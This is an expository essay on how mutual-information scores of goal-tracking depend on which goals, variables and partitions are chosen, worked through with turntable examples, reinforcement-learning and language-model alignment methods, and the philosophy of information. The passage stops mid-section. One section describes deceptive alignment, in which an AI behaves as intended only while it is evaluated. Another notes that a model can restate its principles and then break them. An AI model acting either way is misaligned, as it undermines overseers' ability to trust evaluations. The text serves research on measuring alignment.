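# How the choice of variables and resolution changes a mutual-information score of goal-tracking

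## Mutual information as a score of goal-tracking

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Machine-learning researchers have applied it to systems that receive goals, such as a robot sent to a location or a language model given written rules to follow. They treat the goal as one variable and the resulting state of the system or its surroundings as the other. A high score means that the state reveals a lot about the goal, so the system's behaviour depends closely on the goal, while a score of zero means that the goal made no difference to the state.

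The mutual information between goal and state can therefore serve as a goal-tracking score. It requires no hand-designed measure of the distance between a result and its goal, and it takes the same form for robots and for text. But someone must choose which goals to test, which variables to measure at the end and at what resolution, and the same system gets different scores under different choices. So it is unclear whether the score is a property of the system itself or only of the chosen description.

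### Entropy, information and partitions

A probability distribution lists the values that a variable can take and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Entropy condenses such a list into one number, the average uncertainty about the variable. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe it as the mean information necessary to determine the variable's value. For a variable X with finitely many values,

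H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy formula multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Base 2 gives entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When n values are equally likely, entropy is log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight equally likely options carries 3 bits. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely.

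Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, averaged over the values of Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty about X before learning Y minus the uncertainty after:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when the variables are independent, because then Y is no help with X.

All of these formulas require a list of distinct values, and for most real quantities someone has to choose that list. A partition provides one by dividing a variable's possible values into cells, so that each value falls in exactly one cell and values in the same cell are treated as the same. A thermometer that reads in whole degrees partitions temperature into cells one degree wide.

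### A turntable with sixteen positions

Suppose a turntable has 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15 in a circle, so that 0 comes after 15. In each run, a controller commands one position and the turntable rotates. The goal variable G is the commanded position, and the state variable S is the position where the turntable stops. Device A is an unreliable turntable that stops at the commanded position or the next one with equal chance. If the commanded position is 5, it stops at 5 half the time and at 6 the other half.

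Suppose that the controller picks all 16 positions equally often. Then H(G) is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Each stopping position can come about in two ways (a stop at 6 follows a command of 6 or a command of 5), so the 16 stopping positions are equally common too, and H(S) = 4 bits. For any given command two equally likely stopping positions remain, so H(S|G) = 1 bit. Device A's score is

I(G;S) = H(S) − H(S|G) = 4 − 1 = 3 bits

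A turntable that never missed would score 4 bits here, and one whose stopping position was unrelated to the command would score 0. Device A misses half the time but still scores 3 bits, because its misses always land one position away. A turntable with only eight positions that never missed would also score 3 bits.

### Commanded goals and achieved states

The score took this form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers usually write a reward for each task. Two research groups wanted agents that could reach any requested state without a hand-written reward, and both used the mutual information between the state the agent was told to reach and the state it reached.

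Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, built their method on the fact that this quantity splits in two different ways. The uncertainty about the pair (G, S) equals the uncertainty about G plus whatever remains about S once G is known, so H(G,S) = H(G) + H(S|G). Taking the variables in the other order gives H(G,S) = H(S) + H(G|S). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging,

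I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

For Device A, a stop at 6 leaves two possible commands, 5 and 6, so H(G|S) is 1 bit and the second calculation also gives 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

In the first version, a large H(S) means that the agent visits many states, and a small H(S|G) means that the goal largely determines which state it reaches. Rewarding H(S) alone would produce an agent that visits many states regardless of its goal. In the second version, a large H(G) rewards setting diverse goals, and a small H(G|S) rewards reaching states from which the goal can be inferred. Pong and colleagues criticized earlier work for mostly ignoring H(G). That term is hard to raise when goals are camera images, because almost no random array of pixels depicts anything. Their algorithm therefore sampled states that the agent had already visited, gave the rare ones extra weight, and trained a model on the weighted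 sample to propose the next round of goals. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the proposed goals approach a uniform distribution over all valid states. A physical robot trained this way learned to open a door from images in about five hours, with no hand-designed reward.

An agent that sets its own goals achieves something by increasing H(G), the entropy of those goals. When someone evaluates a finished system, however, H(G) describes only the goals used to test it, and testing a wider range of goals raises the maximum possible score without improving the system.

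In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), the earlier of the two projects, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues wrote the same objective as the entropy of the goal plus the average log-probability of the goal given the final state. They dropped the entropy term because the agent's policy has no influence on it. They could not compute the other term exactly, so they replaced the true probability with a learned estimate, which can only make the result smaller. They described the remaining objective as a game between two players. An "imitator" receives a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. A "teacher" sees only the final state and has to pick the goal from a line-up that includes decoys. Training improves both players, and the teacher's learned measure of similarity becomes the imitator's reward. The resulting agent, DISCERN, learned to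 reach a wide variety of visually specified goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and 3D mazes. When a goal image contained objects outside the agent's control, the agent tended to match the parts it could control.

Neither project explained why an agent that makes its goal easy to guess should also be good at reaching it. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, supply much of the missing theory. For goals drawn evenly from N states, they prove that the success rate x (the chance of being in the commanded state at the set time) puts a floor under the mutual information:

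I(G;S) ≥ log₂ N − h(x) − (1 − x) log₂(N − 1)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. They also prove a ceiling, which holds for "consistent" systems, meaning those that reach each state at least as often when aiming for it as when aiming for another. Device A is consistent and has x = 0.5. With N = 16 the floor comes to about 1.05 bits and the ceiling to exactly 3. A turntable that hit its target half the time and otherwise stopped at random among the other 15 positions would sit on the floor. Device A sits on the ceiling. So two devices with the same success rate can differ almost threefold in score, and the whole difference lies in how they miss.

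The ceiling also implies a minimum hit rate for a given score, so a consistent turntable that scores 3 bits must hit its target at least half the time. Without consistency, this inference can fail. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person uses an AI-assisted interface. The paper defines goal revelation as the information between the person's goal and the full sequence of states that follows. There are two goals, and the interface delivers the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Rewiring the interface so that each goal produces the other's outcome leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, but the person then never gets what they want.

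This follows from the definition, since mutual information depends only on how well the states distinguish the goals, not on which state goes with which goal. That pairing matters little for a system that sets its own goals, but a great deal for one that serves someone else's. In the second case, a high score needs a separate check that the system reaches the goals its states reveal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also distinguish goal revelation from empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions could influence future states, whatever the agent's goals. In another of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person seven switches unrelated to them. Empowerment is then 9 bits and revelation is 0. A second assistant freezes the switches and unblocks the goals, so empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits and revelation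 rises to the full 2 bits. A measure of whether goals affect outcomes therefore has to include the goal in the calculation.

### Written principles and responses

In language models, a written instruction replaces the commanded position, and text replaces the final state. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman et al., 2024) introduced SAMI, a training method whose objective is the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X), where C is a "constitution" (a short set of principles), Y is the model's response and X is the user's query. Conditioning on X means measuring the information between principles and response separately for each query and then averaging, so that differences between queries don't obscure the effect of the principles.

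SAMI has one language model write principles and their opposites, then combines them into contrasting constitutions. The model being trained answers each query under each constitution. SAMI compares how probable each response is under the constitution it was written under with how probable it is under the others, and adjusts the model to widen the gap. The average of these comparisons gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which can't be computed exactly for free text. Nobody labels responses as good or bad, and in the experiments with the smaller models, training took only twelve gradient steps over three rounds.

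Training optimised the bound directly, so its rise doesn't show that the models followed their principles better. To test that separately, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two responses fitted the principles better. In dialogue, the trained Mistral 7B beat the same model before this training on 66% of queries that called for helpfulness and 77% of those that called for harmlessness. Against the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, it won 54% and 57%. Each dialogue figure comes from 250 queries, which implies a standard error of about three percentage points, so 54% is hard to distinguish from a tie. On summarisation, with principles from a weaker model, the trained Mistral 7B won 71% against its untrained version but only 47% against the instruction-tuned one. Llama 3 70B, trained on more varied principles and allowed to reason before answering, won 67% against its untrained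 version on principles that it had not seen in training.

Before any training, Mistral 7B's bound was 1.27 on the helpfulness queries, 1.91 on the harmlessness queries and 0.10 on summarisation. The model was the same each time, so these differences came from the principles and the queries. Too much training on the objective made the model produce gibberish, so the information a response carries about its constitution is a poor guide to quality once training optimises heavily for it.

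Later work has used the same idea and had similar problems. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, propose MIPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the response it wrote for the actual prompt over one it wrote for a random, unrelated prompt. In the conference version, *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, most of the models, which had one to seven billion parameters, gained 3–16% on personalisation over prompting alone, and gains on mathematics and multiple-choice questions ranged from 1% to 20%. *UpSkill* (2026) applies an information reward to make a model's answers more varied. Training on that reward alone raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, but it often collapsed within 2,000 steps.

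Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, go furthest in treating mutual information as a measurement. Working at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, they trained a one-billion-parameter model using the broadcaster's editorial policies as principles. At each training step, they report a lower bound on how strongly the model's written reasoning encodes a target principle. They propose this bound as a proxy for adherence that developers can track like accuracy. It is a weak proxy because, as with the rewired interface above, a model that reliably did the opposite of each principle would encode it just as strongly.

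### Intended goals, actual goals and behaviour

All of these projects take the goal from outside the system, as a command or a text. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) adds the goal the system actually has, to distinguish two failures, goal drift and deceptive alignment. A system whose goal has drifted sincerely pursues something other than what people intended, while a deceptively aligned system knows what they intended and acts accordingly only while they are watching.

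Young illustrates this with two gardens whose owners both want native plants in a natural arrangement. The system running the first garden has come to think of beauty as geometry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains its choices. The system running the second wants to save effort, so it grows a monoculture of grass and puts in native flowers whenever the owner visits.

The formal version has four variables: H, the human's intended goal; A, the agent's actual goal; B, its behaviour; and O, which is 1 when someone is evaluating the agent and 0 otherwise. In a well-aligned system, I(H;A) is close to the entropy of H, I(A;B) is close to the entropy of A, and behaviour does not depend on O once A is known. Under goal drift, I(H;A) is low, but A and B stay tightly linked whether or not the agent is being evaluated. Under deception, the link between A and B weakens during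 evaluation, so I(A;B|O=1) is far below I(A;B|O=0).

The framework helps locate a failure, because a score between intended goal and behaviour alone would not distinguish between the two gardens. But Young concedes that neither H nor A is directly accessible in a large language model, and calls full measurement a "long-term (if possible at all)" aim. The evaluator also sees only behaviour under observation, where the two failures can look alike.

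Better instruments would not fix two further problems. First, a system that consistently swapped its owners' tastes, giving hexagons to everyone who wanted nature and nature to everyone who wanted hexagons, would have drifted completely but still have the maximum I(H;A). Second, the formulas work only if goals vary. Young sketches an experiment in which a simulated agent is supposed to collect one type of item but gets more reward for collecting another when nobody is evaluating it. Young expects I(H;A) to be low for the deceptive agent. But the human's goal never changes in that set-up, so its entropy is zero, and I(H;A) is zero even for a perfectly faithful agent.

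### Ensemble, variables and partition

That last problem comes from the choice of ensemble, which is the set of runs, with their probabilities, over which the score is computed. Every score of this kind requires this choice, but it is usually made without comment. For Device A, the ensemble was 16 equally frequent commands with an even chance of overshooting on each. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state explicitly that their measure depends on an assumed list of goals and their probabilities.

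The choice of variables determines what counts as the goal and what counts as the state. The studies above use a final position, a whole sequence of states, a written response or a stretch of reasoning, and these can give different scores for the same system. For example, Modirshanechi and colleagues describe agents that take a different route for each skill but always end in the same place. An observer could identify the skill perfectly from the route but would learn nothing about it from the endpoint.

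The partition determines which values of those variables count as different. The turntable calculation used the finest partition, which puts each of the 16 positions in its own cell. A coarser partition can change the score.

The ensemble, variables and partition together make up a description, and Device A scores 3 bits under the description just given. Calculating the score from recorded runs instead of known probabilities adds estimation error. In practice the ensemble comes first, because it fixes H(G), and no system can score higher than H(G).

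## Choosing which goals and conditions vary

A single run of the turntable produces one command and one stopping position, say 5 and 5. Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, so it can't be calculated from that pair alone. Someone has to specify which other commands and positions could have occurred, and how often.

A single run can have a figure of its own, but the figure needs the same specification. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, a philosophical account of how things like alarm calls carry information, uses a measure that amounts here to comparing how probable a state is given the goal with how probable it is overall:

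log₂ [p(s|g) / p(s)]

The average of this quantity over all runs is the mutual information. For the turntable that hits half the time and misses at random, with 16 equally likely commands, each hit counts for 3 bits. Each miss counts for −0.91 bits, because the position reached was less likely under that command than overall. The average is again 1.05 bits. But p(s) is the state's frequency over all possible runs, so the figure for one run depends on the others that could have happened.

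### One turntable, three ensembles

Device D always stops at the commanded position. H(S|G) is therefore zero and its score equals H(G), which depends only on whoever picks the commands. If all 16 commands are equally likely, the score is 4 bits. Now suppose a factory needs position 0 in 90% of runs and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining 15 positions, so that each of those has a probability of 1/150. Then

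H(G) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 150 ≈ 0.14 + 0.72 = 0.86 bits

If the factory only ever commands position 0, the score is 0 bits. Device A drops in the same way:

| Commands | Device D | Device A |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 equally likely | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Position 0 in 90% of runs | 0.86 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Always position 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The gap between a perfect turntable and one that misses half the time shrinks from 1 bit to 0.15 bits and then disappears. Dividing each score by H(G) doesn't remove the dependence on the ensemble. Device A's normalized score rises from 75% of the maximum to 83%, and in the last row it is undefined because both the score and H(G) are zero.

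The score depends on which goals are tested as well as how often each one is. If a tester commands only the even positions, equally often, Devices A and D both score 3 bits, because an overshoot to an odd position still identifies the command. Changing the list of goals can also reverse a ranking. For example, a turntable might reach the commanded position for commands 0 to 7 but jam at 8 for any command of 8 or higher. It scores 2.5 bits over all 16 commands, less than Device A's 3, but 3 bits over commands 0 to 7 alone, where Device A scores only about 2.1.

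The ensemble also includes conditions other than the goal, and whether an overshoot counts as noise depends on which of these the tester holds constant. Suppose Device A overshoots exactly when it carries a heavy load, rather than at random. It scores 4 bits when tested only with light loads. It also scores 4 bits when tested only with heavy loads, because every stop is then one position past the command. It scores 3 bits when tested with an even mixture of loads and no record of which load it carried.

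### Systems with one fixed goal

The zero in the table's last row is awkward if the score is meant to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. A turntable that its maker has locked to position 5 returns there from any starting position, however often someone pushes it away. Most people would call that goal-directed, yet it scores zero, the same as a seized turntable that never moves.

One way to get a positive score is to vary the goal across systems. Sixteen locked turntables, each fixed at a different position, give 4 bits. But that score describes the batch as a whole, and no single turntable responds to anything. Another way is to keep the goal fixed and vary the conditions. If the turntable locked to 5 starts from a random position, the uncertainty about its position falls from 4 bits to 0. That drop is a reasonable measure of control, but it is not the mutual information between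 goal and state.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, also keep the goal fixed, but vary the whole environment to find how much an agent's success implies about its surroundings. Each environment has n states, with m possible actions in each, and is defined by a list of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent's reward depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. An analyst who knows nothing about the environment starts by treating all lists of probabilities as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the analyst exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

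The proof divides the space of environments into regions according to which policy is optimal. Two policies can tie only on a set of environments with no volume, because the difference in their reward is a very smooth (real analytic) function of the probabilities and isn't zero everywhere. Almost every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy.

The regions also have equal volumes. Two policies might differ only in one state, where one presses a red button and the other a blue button. If we swap the effects of the two buttons in that state, pressing blue does what pressing red did before, so in any environment where the red policy was optimal, the blue policy is optimal after the swap. The swap only exchanges entries in the list of probabilities, which leaves volume unchanged, so the two regions are the same size. Policies that differ in several states need a swap in each. Learning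 the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of mⁿ equal regions, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. With two states and four actions, there are 16 regions and the policy provides 4 bits, as for Device D with 16 equally likely commands.

The result holds whether reward is added up over a fixed period, discounted over time or averaged over the long run. It applies to any reward that isn't the same in every state, so an agent that seeks state 1 and an agent that seeks state 7 get the same number. It holds only for optimal policies that have no randomness or memory and observe the state fully.

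It also requires the prior, the analyst's starting distribution over environments, to stay the same under the swaps, so that no action is more promising than another beforehand. The prior need not be uniform. For priors without this symmetry, n log₂ m is only an upper limit. For example, if the analyst gave one of 16 policies a 90% probability of being optimal and divided the rest equally among the others, learning which policy is optimal would give 0.86 bits.

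An environment with 10 states and 4 actions gives a score of 20 bits. That is little compared with the 360 independent probabilities needed to specify the environment, but the score depends on how the analyst models it. If the analyst also records whether a light is on, the 10 states become 20 and the score rises to 40 bits, even though the agent and the room are the same. The extra 20 bits come from a new uniform prior over the larger model, which treats the lit and unlit versions of each state as unrelated. An analyst who knew that the light made no difference would expect the same action to be best in both versions, and would again get 20 bits. Splitting every action into a fast and a slow version would raise the original 20 bits to 30. Some measures of causation also reset the ensemble at each level of description.

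### Watching goals and setting them

An engineer can calculate a score from a factory's records, using the commands that happened to occur, or intervene by drawing each command at random and sending it to the turntable. The two methods can give very different scores.

Suppose the cable between the controller and the turntable has come loose, but both follow the same printed timetable. The turntable still stops at the commanded position every time, and if the timetable uses all 16 positions equally, the score is 4 bits. If the engineer then draws commands at random, the turntable keeps following the timetable and the score falls to 0. The timetable had determined both the goal and the state, and the command had no effect on the turntable. The score would also be 4 bits if an operator filled in the command log afterwards by copying down where the turntable stopped. Logs from a language model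 could mislead in a similar way if users who ask for formal answers also tend to write formal questions, and the model copies the tone of the question.

Records can also understate what a system does, as with Device D in the factory that only ever needs position 0.

Intervening on the goals prevents common causes from confounding the score, but the engineer still has to decide how often to set each goal. Philosophers of biology faced the same choice when they used mutual information to measure how finely a cause controls its effect. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) defined such a measure over interventions on the cause, and showed that it isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states.

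One of their examples is a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells can cut and rejoin the gene's transcript in 38,016 ways, a process called alternative splicing, and each way can lead to a different protein. Weber (2016) reviews the calculation in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*. Among the neurons of one fly's brain, splicing scores 15.2 bits and DNA scores 0, because the DNA sequence is the same in every neuron. DNA is like the locked turntable here. The sequence still influences the protein, even though its score is 0.

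### The reference-class problem

Philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades in theories of natural information, the kind that smoke carries about fire. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) framed the debate by defining when a signal carries the information that something is the case. The signal must make it certain when combined with what the receiver already knows, and the receiver's knowledge alone must not be enough. The same signal can therefore carry different information to different people. *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* (Rathkopf, 2017) gives the example of a politician who picks one of four prepared speeches at random. The speechwriter gets exactly 2 bits, as soon as the opening words reveal which speech it is. Most of the audience gets much more information.

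Dretske wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, but critics objected that his definition of information already relied on knowledge. He answered that the receiver's knowledge came from earlier signals, which the same definition covers, and that the chain eventually reaches a signal that required no prior knowledge. Scarantino writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details. Dretske also argued that information can be relative without being subjective, as weight is. People weigh less on the Moon, but their weight isn't a matter of opinion. This is a good answer to the charge that information is arbitrary even once the background is settled. But it doesn't settle the background, because while a person is standing either on the Earth or on the Moon, a run of a turntable belongs to many ensembles at once.

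Few real signals make anything certain, so later accounts require only that a signal change the probability of what it is about. *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* (Stegmann, 2015) compares several of these accounts, including Nicholas Shea's, which requires a signal to raise the probability within some region of space and time, for a common natural reason. The region still has to be chosen. This is a case of the reference-class problem, which arises because one event belongs to many classes and its probability differs from class to class.

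Ruth Millikan pressed the objection with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Northern varieties swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down into water with less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, the same direction leads up. In an idealised version, the magnet is equally likely to point left or right, and it always points to the side with less oxygen in the north and to the other side in the south. The magnet then carries 1 bit about oxygen in either hemisphere alone, and 0 bits over both together. Millikan pointed out that one bacterium lies within infinitely many regions, including absurdly shaped ones, and that Shea had given no rule for choosing among them.

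Millikan's own solution was to use the samples that the animal or its species has actually encountered. This rule is appealing because it explains why the northern figure is the one that matters to a northern bacterium. But it makes information depend on who uses the signal, and Stegmann reports that this worry led Millikan to give up the idea of natural information as an objective commodity. Scarantino accepts the dependence from the start, treating information as a relation between a signal, a state of affairs and a set of background data. He argues that the amount of information is objective once all three are fixed, just as a car's velocity is objective relative to an observer.

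Scarantino's reply is probably the best available, but it moves the choice from the reference class to the background data. Changing the interpretation of probability may not help either. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations, as well as theories that equate probability with frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more optimistic about prediction. They argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

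### What could fix the ensemble

The most obvious choice is to use the goals and conditions the system meets in deployment, as often as it meets them. If a factory needs position 0 in 90% of runs, the 0.86 bits measures how much the command affects what happens there. But the figure changes whenever the factory's orders change. Weber makes the same complaint about using actual variation in biology, which he thinks makes it difficult to compare contexts systematically. The frequencies may also be unknown. He notes that Griffiths and colleagues meant to use actual frequencies but, for lack of data, treated all 38,016 splice variants as equally common. If a few variants dominated, the true figure could be well below 15.2 bits.

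Deployment frequencies also give little weight to rare failures. If Device D develops a fault and goes to 0 whenever the command is 15, its score in the factory falls only from 0.86 to 0.80 bits. That small drop would understate the seriousness of the fault if position 15 is where the machine releases a trapped hand.

A design specification avoids some of this. It lists the goals and conditions a system should handle, so testers can settle the ensemble before seeing any results and reuse it at another site. The weights remain a convention, and equal weights over everything physically possible would include cases nobody cares about. For biology, Weber counts only relevant variation, meaning changes that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For a turntable, this would roughly mean the commands its controller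 can send and the loads its bearings can carry.

Living things have no specification, but Rathkopf argues that biological function can take its place. Neuroscientists estimate that H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system, transmits 81 bits per second. They test it with moving stripes because they have good evidence that it signals horizontal motion to the muscles that steer the fly. If its function were different, they would need different stimuli. If they repeat a single stimulus, the neuron keeps firing but transmits no information, for the same reason that a fixed goal scores zero. When a neuron's function is unclear, or it has several functions that experiments can't separate, Rathkopf expects no estimate to be final. Brette (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, is more sceptical of the practice, because what a neuron appears to encode depends on experimental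 details that its activity does not convey. A general-purpose language model is a harder case than H1, because people give it goals that nobody listed in advance.

Where a single failure could be serious, a tester might prefer a worst-case score, such as the lowest score on any pair of equally likely goals. Some restriction like this is needed, because a constant command would give every device 0 bits. Device D scores 1 bit on every pair. Device A scores 1 bit on most pairs but only 0.5 on neighbouring positions, because a stop at 6 could follow a command of 5 or 6. The faulty turntable that confuses 15 with 0 scores 0 bits on that pair, although the fault lowered its score by only 0.06 bits in the factory's ensemble. However, a turntable with one bad command gets the same worst-case score as one that never moves.

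## Choosing what to measure in the system and its surroundings

Once the goals and conditions are settled, the tester has to decide what to measure in each run. So far the state variable S has been only the turntable's stopping position. The tester could add the load, the motor current, the time taken or a photograph of the whole room. Adding any of these might raise the score but cannot lower it.

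### What an extra variable adds

Suppose a tester already reads S and is thinking of reading T as well. The chain rule for mutual information splits the new score in two:

I(G;S,T) = I(G;S) + I(G;T|S)

The left-hand side is the information that S and T together carry about the goal, G. The last term is the information T adds once S is known, and it equals H(G|S) − H(G|S,T). It can't be negative, because learning T never raises uncertainty about G on average, although a single reading of T can.

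The version of Device A that overshoots exactly when it carries a heavy load scored 3 bits over an even mixture of loads. Recording the load as well shows whether the turntable overshot, which adds 1 bit and brings the score to the full 4. A second sensor reading the same stopping position would not raise the score.

The load alone carries 0 bits about the command, since a heavy load is equally likely under any command. The chain rule therefore gives 3 + 1 bits if the tester starts with the position and 0 + 4 bits if the tester starts with the load. The total is 4 bits either way, but the number of bits the load contributes depends on the order.

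Adding variables never lowers the score, so measuring everything in the room would always score at least as high as measuring less. A tester therefore can't choose variables by looking for the highest score.

### Records of the goal

Suppose the operator sets the command on a dial, and the tester counts the dial as part of the state. Anyone who reads the dial knows the command, so the score is 4 bits for every turntable, including one that has seized. A partial record has a milder effect. If a lamp on the control panel lights up for commands 8 to 15, it reveals which half of the circle the command was in:

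| Device | Position only | Position and lamp | Position and dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized turntable | 0 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Device A | 3 bits | 3.125 bits | 4 bits |
| Device D | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The worst device gains the most from the lamp. Device A gains only an eighth of a bit, because the lamp identifies the command only after stops at 0 and 8.

The dial has to be left out of the state, because including it and then subtracting its share does not distinguish Device D from the seized turntable. By the chain rule, the subtraction leaves I(G;S|D), the information the position adds about the command once the dial D is known. The dial already determines the command, so this term is 0 for both devices.

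For a language model, the prompt is the obvious record of its written principles. If the measured state is the whole transcript, it contains those principles word for word, so a model that ignores them still gets the full score. Scoring only the response doesn't always help, because models often restate their instructions. A model that quoted its principles at the start of every answer and then gave everyone the same advice would also get the full score. ENIGMA's measure of how strongly a model's written reasoning encodes a principle has the same weakness, since a model can copy a principle into its reasoning and then break it in its answer. The model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading and writing, can also hold a record of the prompt.

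Some variables lie between a record and a result. When a turntable seizes, its motor may still draw a current that follows the command, so the current scores 4 bits and the position scores 0. An engineer can infer from the current's score that the command reaches the motor, and so the fault must lie between the motor and the rotating plate, but only the position's score measures how much the command affects where the turntable stops.

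### The complete microscopic state

A tester can easily notice a dial and leave it out of the measurements. But if the tester measures everything, the measurements will inevitably include a record of the goal.

A sealed room, which nothing enters or leaves, contains the turntable, its controller and the dial. Let Xₜ be the room's complete microscopic state at time t, meaning the position and velocity of every particle. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, as in classical mechanics. Each state then leads to exactly one later state, and no two states lead to the same one.

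Let time 0 be the moment when the operator has set the dial but the turntable hasn't moved. The dial's setting is part of X₀, so X₀ determines the command. That leaves no uncertainty about G:

I(G;X₀) = H(G) − H(G|X₀) = 4 − 0 = 4 bits

Now take any later time t. Because no two states lead to the same one, Xₜ determines X₀, and X₀ determines G. So H(G|Xₜ) is also zero, and

I(G;Xₜ) = H(G) = 4 bits

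The score is therefore at its maximum before the turntable moves, and it stays there whether the turntable works perfectly, misses or never moves. Resetting the dial and burning the command log would not lower the score, because the smoke and heat would still differ microscopically from one command to another. If the operator is also inside the sealed room, the same reasoning applies to earlier times, so the state an hour before the choice already carries all 4 bits. The reasoning applies only from the command's arrival if the command comes from outside.

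Reversibility also constrains how a device can reach a goal at all. Suppose Device D starts each run at a random position p and has to end at the commanded position g. Sixteen different starting positions then lead to the same final position, which reversible laws forbid unless something else in the room ends up different in each case. It could be a counter, initially at zero, that finishes at p:

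(g, p, 0) → (g, g, p)

Before the move, the command and the starting position each contribute 4 bits of entropy and the counter contributes none, for a total of 8 bits. After the move, the command determines the position, so the position adds no entropy, but the counter adds 4 bits and the total is still 8. In a real turntable, the information about the starting position would go mostly into heat.

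Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that the uncertainty about a goal-directed system's state falls only in a description that leaves something out. Such systems reach the same end from many starting points, which reduces the uncertainty about their state. For example, a ball that could have been anywhere in a football stadium ends up in the goal. A complete description of the universe would not show this fall, because its entropy never changes.

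Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas, letting molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who tracks only the gas sees its entropy fall and could describe the gas as having the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from, and it can't erase those records without using energy. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, entropy stays constant and the goal disappears. Samengo attributes knowledge to observers rather than to the components of a system.

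Samengo's criterion is very broad. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point satisfies it, and Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, seems to be enough. Samengo adds that people ascribe goals only when the source of order isn't obvious or would take too many resources to represent, and when doing so helps them predict. If the demon stopped working on some days, treating the gas as having a goal of shrinking would predict its behavior poorly on those days. So observers choose the variables, but they can still be wrong about how those variables behave.

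Samengo's criterion also differs from a goal-tracking score because it works for a system with one fixed goal, such as the turntable locked to position 5. But it depends on leaving out whatever holds the starting position, just as the score depends on leaving out whatever holds the command. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) makes the same point about computers, arguing that the total system presumably conserves information, so information can flow or increase only relative to a subsystem. The paper leaves open whether any notion of increase is independent of the observer.

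The turntable's stopping position is a useful subsystem because it carries 0 bits about the command before the move and up to 4 bits after it. A proposed state variable that already has a positive score before the device acts probably contains a record of the goal.

### Variables that are informative only together

Measuring too little causes the opposite error. Suppose a device stores the command in two registers of four binary digits each. The first register holds a random key, with all 16 values equally likely. The second holds the exclusive-or of the command and the key, which has a 1 only where their digits differ. If the command is 5 (0101) and the key is 12 (1100), the second register holds 9 (1001).

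The first register holds a random key that is independent of the command, so it carries 0 bits about the command. The second holds the exclusive-or of the command and the key. It also carries 0 bits, because the random key makes all 16 values equally likely whatever the command is. Together the registers carry 4 bits, because taking the exclusive-or of their values recovers the command. For example, 1001 and 1100 give the command 0101.

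This can happen without any encryption. Suppose a box lands at a random position beside the turntable in each run, and the command sets how many positions past the box the turntable should stop. If the turntable always stops in the right place, its stopping position alone scores 0 bits, as does the position of the box, but the two positions together score 4 bits. A tester who recorded only the turntable would conclude that the commands had no effect on it.

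A tester who checks candidate variables one at a time and discards those that score zero would therefore discard the ones that matter here. Checking every combination avoids this, but even ten candidates have 1,023 combinations.

### The computer and its casing

In 2021 Alex Flint, looking for a physical definition of knowledge, described a case in which too many things carry information about an object's location. A computer with a camera sits inside a shipping container, scans it for the object, and records in memory where the object is. Over many runs with the object in different places, the scan raises the mutual information between the memory and the object's location, whatever format the computer stores the location in.

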